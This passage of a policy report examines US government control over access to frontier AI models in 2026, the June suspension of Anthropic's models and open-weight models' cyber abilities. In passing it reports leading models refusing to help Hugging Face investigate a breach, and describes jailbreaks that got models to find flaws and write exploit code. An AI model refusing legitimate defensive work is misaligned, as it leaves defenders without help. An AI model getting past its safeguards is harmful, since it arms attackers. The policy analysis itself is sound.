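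This works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen login or a dishonest employee, but if the customer is the attacker, the warning goes to the people who planned the attack. The arrangement is reasonable for a bank with a large security department and its own regulators. For a small or new customer in a dangerous tier, the host should probably keep the right to read flagged conversations itself, and say so before the customer signs.

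## Approving customers and withdrawing access: the United States in 2026

During 2026 the US government began to decide which organisations could use certain AI models, and in June it forced two models off the market. These events provide evidence on how to choose customers and how to withdraw a model quickly, both of which any certification system would need to do. They provide no evidence on how well certificates would work, because the government did not certify anyone, and cloud hosts did not have to meet a security standard or check their customers before offering the models.

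### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first customers itself. In early April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers during testing, according to AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026). Because criminals could exploit such flaws before anyone repaired them, Anthropic kept the model off general sale and offered it through Project Glasswing, a closed programme for defensive security work. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the programme grew to about 200 vetted organisations, including government agencies, Apple and Microsoft, and that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

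At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the programme, for a total of about 120, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). Officials had some grounds for concern, because a small group from a private online forum had reportedly gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. But no rule gave the government a say over the list, and there was no procedure for Anthropic to answer the objection.

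OpenAI started Daybreak in May, and at that point both companies still decided for themselves whom to admit.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May, but cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks lobbied against the order. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to trusted partners. The final order cut this to 30 days.

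The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a three-step process. First, officials run a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Finally, the developer and the government together select trusted partners, which get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

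The order places the 30 days before a model's release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. It sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with those partners, so a developer could finish the government's review on time and still not know when it could sell the model to everyone else. Even 30 days is a long time in this industry. Anthropic released new versions of its top models in June, August and November, so a full review would have taken up roughly a third to a half of the time between releases.

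The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. But it leaves every agency's existing legal powers in place, so it didn't prevent the Commerce Department from demanding a licence under export law ten days later. The order also gives nobody an enforceable right, so a utility that fails to become a trusted partner can't sue on the basis of the order.

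People disagreed from the start about how much the order would do. Senator Bernie Sanders thought a voluntary scheme did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the voluntary label a fiction and expected officials to use the order to gain control over AI (both quoted by Lennett). The law firm Skadden warned its clients that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

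### The shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable went on general sale, while Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply,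 according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Threatened with penalties and short of time, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been quick, but it would have missed a French engineer in Boston and wrongly blocked an American on holiday in Spain.

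The government gave Anthropic few reasons. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of the company's models being diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by the Miami Herald. That did not tell the company what had gone wrong. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only spoken evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards by prompting it.

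The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which hosts Claude on Bedrock. They had prompted Fable into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

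Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that comparison, so an independent source would be better, and there is some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to an Associated Press story in AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives also asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing in a letter that it had taken the best models away from people defending networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

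### Access returns in stages

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

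The second letter was much easier to carry out than the first. Anthropic could not sort millions of users by nationality, but it could open the model to a list of named organisations, as AWS had already done with Mythos Preview in April. The government exempted foreign employees of approved organisations, so it now relied on employers to control their staff instead of relying on nationality. A certified-access law should probably start with the same approach, because hosts generally know which organisation holds an account but often don't know the nationality of the person typing.

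On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked it to limit the launch because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed to this, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders.

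OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison with Mythos. Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, using about a third as much output. But in tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack without producing a complete working attack on its own. A cautious official could reasonably have wanted more testing. The government's request to OpenAI also weakened the complaint that Anthropic was being singled out, although Anthropic had faced a legal order with penalties rather than a request.

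The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. OpenAI put Sol on general sale on 9 July.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General sale | Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US institutions | About 20 approved customers |
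| 1–8 July | General sale | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 9 July | General sale | Approved US organisations | General sale |

For several days at the end of June, approved institutions could use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable, the safer one. This makes some sense, because the government had vetted the Mythos customers, but for Fable it had to rely entirely on safeguards that it had just come to doubt.

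Anthropic got Fable back on sale partly by changing those safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and reported that this stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable now passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, even though Anthropic says the bypass it fixes gave attackers nothing new.

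Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

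### How voluntary the process was

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 too, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval process, according to Quartz (2026). Altman described a collaborative exchange in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

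The White House denied approving anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. The official's statement is correct as a description of the executive order.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, described the position differently in Congress that month. Asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process (S&P Global, 2026). A developer that has seen a rival lose its main product on a Friday evening will treat a request from the same officials almost as a command.

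In mid-July the government appeared to be taking over the companies' access lists. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). It would do so through Gold Eagle, a new government cybersecurity programme. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* describes the same report more cautiously, saying that future releases "could" require approval for each partner. It is therefore unclear whether Glasswing and Daybreak already needed permission for each new member in July or only expected to need it. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

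### An unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework for reviews, and they finished by the deadline of 1 August. The White House then declined to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials discussed the framework with large technology companies on 4 August, and news emerged the next day that it would exempt open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

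CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then, groups from the left and the right had jointly asked the White House to release it. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have already read the framework, since smaller developers must guess what officials will want from them.

Customers had a similar problem. That month The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies did not know how to get it. A regional electricity company might have an excellent case for early access because a hostile state would want to damage its equipment. But without published criteria, it couldn't tell whether to apply, what evidence to collect, or whether officials had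 already rejected it. Partners may also have obligations, since the government may ask them to disclose sensitive information and to keep collaborating with it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

Anthropic released its November models the same way as in July. Fable 5.2 went on general sale, directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 stayed limited to approved partners. It is unclear how much of this the government decided and how much was Anthropic's own policy, and outside customers have no easy way to find out.

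### The government's reasons

The government had serious grounds for acting quickly. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. If officials had ignored such a warning and a hospital network had then gone down, they would have deserved serious blame.

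Fable's safeguards were also less certain than a buyer might assume. Anthropic says nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but expects that someone eventually will. An attacker who found one would keep quiet about it. Officials could not know at first whether Amazon's report described a minor bypass or the first sign of something worse, and waiting a month to find out might have allowed harm.

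Semafor reported that American officials were also worried about diversion through particular Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic had chosen those partners by its own standards, without access to government intelligence. According to Axios, the administration also claimed that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously before the letter. If so, a direct order was at least a reliable way to get the company's attention.

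These reasons support giving the government the power to suspend a model, which Anthropic agrees it should have. They are less convincing as a defence of how the government used that power in June. Officials could have good reasons to hide a jailbreak from the public, since publishing it would help attackers. Withholding the details from Anthropic is much harder to justify, because only Anthropic could fix the problem. The shutdown also didn't protect anyone from the other models that could do the same thing and stayed on sale throughout.

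Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. That evaluation may include evidence that outsiders haven't seen. But Kessler also confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter, unlike licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. CAISI, which Kessler named as the government's assessor, is part of Commerce, the department that issued the order. So nobody outside Commerce was responsible for asking whether a worldwide licence requirement was a sensible response to one report.

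Members of both parties noticed this. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised the use of private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. According to a more forgiving analysis in Just Security, one-off directives may be the Commerce Department's only option unless the government is willing to adopt broader safety rules. This is probably right, and it is a reason to write those rules before the next emergency.

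### Independent assessors and published criteria

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, proposes two changes to the executive order. It mainly objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to notice a technical mistake. It also objects that there were still no established criteria for trusted partners.

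The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as assessors to check the NSA's work. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services under FedRAMP.

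The centres would be much less likely than a commercial assessor to go easy on a developer, but they would be only partly protected from government pressure. They depend on the government for most of their work, and the proposal counts their existing relationships with the security agencies as an advantage. A centre might correct the NSA on how to score a test but hesitate to tell the Defense Department that a politically popular restriction had no basis. Publishing a short, unclassified summary of each assessment would help, because Congress and the developer could then see whether the agency had followed the assessor's advice.

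Adding an assessor would also take time. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. That seems plausible for three or four models a year, but it would be harder if the threshold dropped and the centres had to test every new version within 30 days.

The second change would make the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function. A purely illustrative set might require an applicant to:

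- operate infrastructure whose failure would endanger the public, or maintain software that such infrastructure uses
- have staff who can repair the flaws that the model finds
- control who inside the organisation can log in
- disclose its owners and any foreign government links

With a published list of criteria, the electricity company could tell whether it qualified. A refused applicant could see which criterion it had failed, and a journalist could ask why a company that met none of them had been approved. Representative Lori Trahan complained in June that appointees were choosing the customers with "No law. No process. No oversight." Published criteria would address part of this criticism, although officials would still need some discretion over intelligence they can't reveal.

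Publishing the criteria would not require publishing the cyber test. If every question on the test were public, developers could train a model to fail it on purpose, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. A list of the functions that make an organisation eligible would reveal very little to attackers, because they can already work out that power stations are important.

The proposal might not have changed the outcome in June. The Commerce Department acted under export law, outside the order's process, so neither an assessor's opinion nor a list of criteria would have bound it. An assessor could have compared Fable with other models within a few days and told officials that the bypass was ordinary. But Lutnick could have disregarded that advice, so the power to suspend a model needs its own limits.

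### A procedure for suspending a model

Under American drug law, the DEA normally has to tell a company why it wants to revoke its registration, and must allow at least 30 days before the company appears to defend itself. If there is an imminent danger to public health or safety, the DEA can suspend the registration at once and hold the hearing afterwards. An AI law could use the same two procedures, with shorter deadlines because a frontier model loses much of its value in a few months.

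| | What happened in June 2026 | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A general risk of diversion, with few details | A published standard, and technical details to the developer the same day |
| Notice | About 90 minutes | None in an emergency, otherwise 30 days |
| Scope | All foreign nationals, which in practice meant everyone | The smallest group or function that the host can reliably cut off |
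| Review | Talks with the department that issued the order | A finding by an outside assessor within seven days |
| Duration | Until further notice | 14 days, renewable with written reasons |
| Appeal | A customer's lawsuit | A court or tribunal with security clearance, open to hosts, developers and customers |

**Grounds.** Governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass would score very low on added ability because Haiku could write the same code. A bypass that let any customer attack a power grid on the first try would score high on nearly every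 criterion. The companies have an obvious interest in a high threshold for action, so a regulator could borrow their criteria but should itself set the scores that trigger a suspension.

**Scope** matters most for ordinary customers. The government tried to cut off a group that Anthropic couldn't identify, so everyone else lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider controls that check users' nationality. For a consumer app, this would mean collecting identity documents from a huge number of people in case the government someday orders some of them cut off. It would be cheaper to require certified hosts to sort customers into a few groups in advance, such as vetted organisations, other businesses and individual users, and to let the regulator suspend each group separately.

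A regulator could also suspend one function without cutting off customers. Fable already sent suspicious security requests to a weaker model, and the fix that ended the dispute was to send more of them there. That Friday night, the government could have asked for a much broader block on security work, then narrowed it once Anthropic had a precise classifier. Programmers' work would have been disrupted for a fortnight, but the insurance clerk could have continued summarising files. Suspending a function would not work against a jailbreak that defeats the classifiers altogether, and a full shutdown may then be the only safe choice. It also would not suit Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, but Mythos has only a few known customers, who can be reached by phone.

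**Review and duration** depend on each other. A suspension that lasts until further notice puts all the pressure on the developer, which loses sales every day and will agree to almost anything to resume them. If the order lapsed after 14 days, the government would have to show an outside assessor why it should be extended. That deadline is realistic, since the government and Anthropic took exactly 14 days to agree on the first customers for Mythos 5 while they were still inventing the process.

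**Appeal** is the hardest part to design, because some of the evidence will be secret. A tribunal could let lawyers with security clearance see it on the developer's behalf and give the developer a summary. Customers should be able to appeal too. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June directive, lost a service it used and had no part in the talks that restored it. A customer would rarely win a case about the model's safety, but it could reasonably ask for an exemption if it showed that it was low-risk and had no alternative.

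An appeal that takes six months is useless to either of them. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and the government lifted them before any judge ruled on whether they were lawful. A tribunal would need to be able to pause an order within days, and to rule on it even after the government withdrew it, so that officials would know the limits of their power next time.

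## Models available outside the certified route

Someone refused by every certified host could still download a model with published weights, use a service in another country, get hold of stolen weights, or use a model trained on the outputs of a better one. The more capable these substitutes are, and the sooner they appear, the less a certificate requirement achieves.

### Four ways around a certified provider

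Open-weight models are the easiest substitute to get. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers that had released highly capable systems with open weights. American companies publish weights too. Amazon, for example, released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December.

The user also needs hardware, and some models need much more than others. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. The files would fit on a consumer hard drive, but running the model would take at least 20 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each (1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5). GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per weight, it would need about 320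 gigabytes. A single server with eight H100s has twice that much memory, and a small criminal group could rent one.

Customers of a foreign host don't need their own hardware to run a model. Moonshot began selling access to a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its API on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying it the same day with an API key, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A foreign host can keep logs and refuse customers just as a certified host can, but under another country's rules.

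Stolen weights would be the best substitute for certified access, because the copy is exactly as capable as the original. A government that stole a model might use it secretly for years, while a criminal might sell or publish it. Customer checks at certified hosts would not stop either of them, so protection against theft depends on security where the weights are stored.

Distillation produces a weaker copy of a model, but it doesn't require a break-in. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before, and several AI researchers doubted there had been enough time, ComplexDiscovery reported. Fable had been on general sale for only about 18 days when K3 appeared on 16 July. Moonshot could hardly have trained the whole model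 in that time, though it might have used Fable's answers to improve a model it had nearly finished.

Certified access would make a restricted model harder to distill, because a host that knows its customers can investigate any who collect answers in bulk. But Fable was on general sale, so a law that restricted only Mythos would leave Fable available to distill.

### How far open models are behind

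The gap between open and closed models depends on what the test measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each open model. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model had appeared.

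These figures may be too low. Raschka points out that developers often have stronger models they haven't released. Open models may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

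For certified access, the gap between open and closed models matters more in dangerous abilities than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open model. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months before it on short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months.

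### The Kimi K3 test

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes two main tests.

The first test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model had to develop an attack from each flaw and earned credit for each stage it reached. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

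The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

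A one-in-ten success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, 22 of them would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, security staff would have a good chance of noticing 21 failed attacks.

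Other features of the test could mislead in either direction. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes, they weren't testing the products that ordinary customers could buy. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so an attacker would not have needed to switch them off. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is also less certain than the estimates for other models, because it came from the browser test alone.

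### Later open models

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading closed models. Researchers at Anthropic were more alarmed. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared its skill at building complete attacks to that of Claude Mythos Preview, and they got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours tighter rules, but Irregular's result is also evidence that open models had improved quickly.

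Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). The downloadable model was still very capable, performing about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

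Mythos 5 was one of the two models the US government restricted in June. Anthropic released it on 9 June. On 4 November, 148 days later, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which performs similarly on these tests, so anyone with enough hardware could run it.

| Test | Open model | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |
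| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated network, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Simulated networks, December (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

In June the security newsletter Risky Business had already declared the argument over restricting Mythos pointless, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. That was premature, because the best open model at the time typically got about a third of the way through the simulated attack. By December the claim was much stronger for Mythos 5, but Anthropic's newer models were still ahead of the open ones.

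### What a few months are worth

A restriction can give defenders time to repair software before attackers have an equally good tool. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used programs, and defenders need four months of early access to find and fix them. The time to spare is the gap minus the repair time:

With a gap of 6.5 months: 6.5 − 4 = 2.5 months to spare

With a gap of 3 months: 3 − 4 = −1, so defenders are a month short

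The four-month repair time is an assumption, and real repairs could take much more or less time. The calculation also assumes that defenders start on the day the closed model is ready, that attackers have to wait for an open model, and that the open model is just as good at finding the same flaws. The second assumption would fail if the closed model were stolen or if a foreign host sold a comparable model earlier.

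A head start that is a month too short is still much better than no restriction. If the model had gone on sale to everyone without safeguards, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time, and the flaws would have been exposed for four months instead of one. Restriction would help less if a public version had good safeguards, because attackers would find that version harder to use.

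Delays in choosing the defenders use up the same time. A water company that becomes an approved partner two months late has two months less:

| Gap | Defenders start at once | Defenders start two months late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month short | 3 months short |
| 5 months | 1 month to spare | 1 month short |
| 6.5 months | 2.5 months to spare | Half a month to spare |

The lower two rows are more realistic for hacking, since the three-month estimate measures general ability. A regulator should still plan for the first row, because the gap in cyber ability has narrowed before.

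The release of Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a real trial of early access for defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. This is good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws, but it doesn't show how many they had fixed before GLM-5.3 arrived, which the calculation requires.

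A fix can even help attackers for a while, because developers of open-source software often publish it before users receive the update, and it reveals where the flaw is. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model therefore may not need to find the flaw. The four months should run until users have installed the update, and software companies could gain some time by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

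The example also suits software much better than biology. A company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can make people immune to a disease that quickly. Extra months might help if governments used them to improve the screening of DNA orders or prepare vaccines, but that work would probably take longer than four months. Open models may be close behind in biology too. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

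### Pushing users out of sight

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access may make AI less safe. People who can't use a supervised service will turn to unofficial tools, foreign providers or models on their own computers, where nobody can see what they do. Countries without large data centres would also become more dependent on a few foreign companies. Gomes is mainly defending open-weight models, but the same argument applies when a certified host refuses a customer.

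Despite export controls, a network smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 before American prosecutors broke it up. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that their employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions caused more harm than they prevented. We can't tell from the smuggling case how many more chips the buyers would have had without controls. The employees in the survey were probably looking for a convenient way to do their jobs, and they could use ordinary chatbots. Under certified access, most people refused a restricted model could still use a protected version from the same company, so they would have little reason to move to an unsupervised one.

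Attackers have an especially strong reason to use models outside the certified route. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign because the attackers were using a service it ran. If they had run an open model on their own servers, no AI company would have seen their requests.

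The drawback of this visibility is that the attackers had a leading model until Anthropic caught them, and they succeeded in a few cases. Refusing them would have left them with a weaker tool but given investigators less evidence. Whether refusal is better depends on how often and how soon hosts catch attackers. A host could sometimes get both advantages by serving a suspicious customer only the protected model and watching what they do with it.

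Gomes proposes controlling open models through the chips they run on. The chips would check and record what they are running, and would limit large jobs that fail the checks. An international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency would supervise the system. This could preserve some control over how models are used even when people share the weights. But it would not cover the many chips already in data centres, and even hosts that can read every request have no reliable way to tell an attack from a security test. The proposal may be useful in the longer term, but a regulator couldn't rely on it today.

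### Barring hubs and clouds

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a government can still act on model weights after they are published. Most people get them from a site such as Hugging Face or use them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of them. Banning a dangerous model would push it into the same underground market as stolen credit cards. Ordinary companies would avoid the model, and MacCarthy thinks many criminals would have more trouble getting it.

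The technology writer Tony Peng raises the common objection that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a ban would mostly stop honest Americans. MacCarthy replies that governments still ban guns and images of child abuse, although some criminals get them anyway. That is a fair answer to the claim that an imperfect ban is useless, but it doesn't settle how useful this ban would be.

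A ban would work best against large models. Few criminals own 20 H100s, so someone who wanted to run Kimi K3 would usually have to rent computing power. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But MacCarthy's ban would mainly affect services that offer the model by name. A customer could still upload a saved copy to a rented server, where the cloud company normally wouldn't notice it.

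Banning models outside the certified route would also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because leading American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A ban would need exceptions for such work, or certified hosts would need to approve security staff fast enough to help in an emergency.

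MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts are the main problem and wants the United States to seek agreement with China. He also suggests requiring foreign developers that sell in the United States to follow American safety rules. That might influence a company such as Moonshot, which has American customers, but it would matter less to a host that sold mainly to criminals.

### Exempting open models

The US government's August framework, by contrast, exempts open models, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Dahlkamp and colleagues. At the time, officials could reasonably defend the exemption by pointing out that open models were less capable than the best American ones. K3.1 Pro's results against Mythos 5 have weakened that defense.

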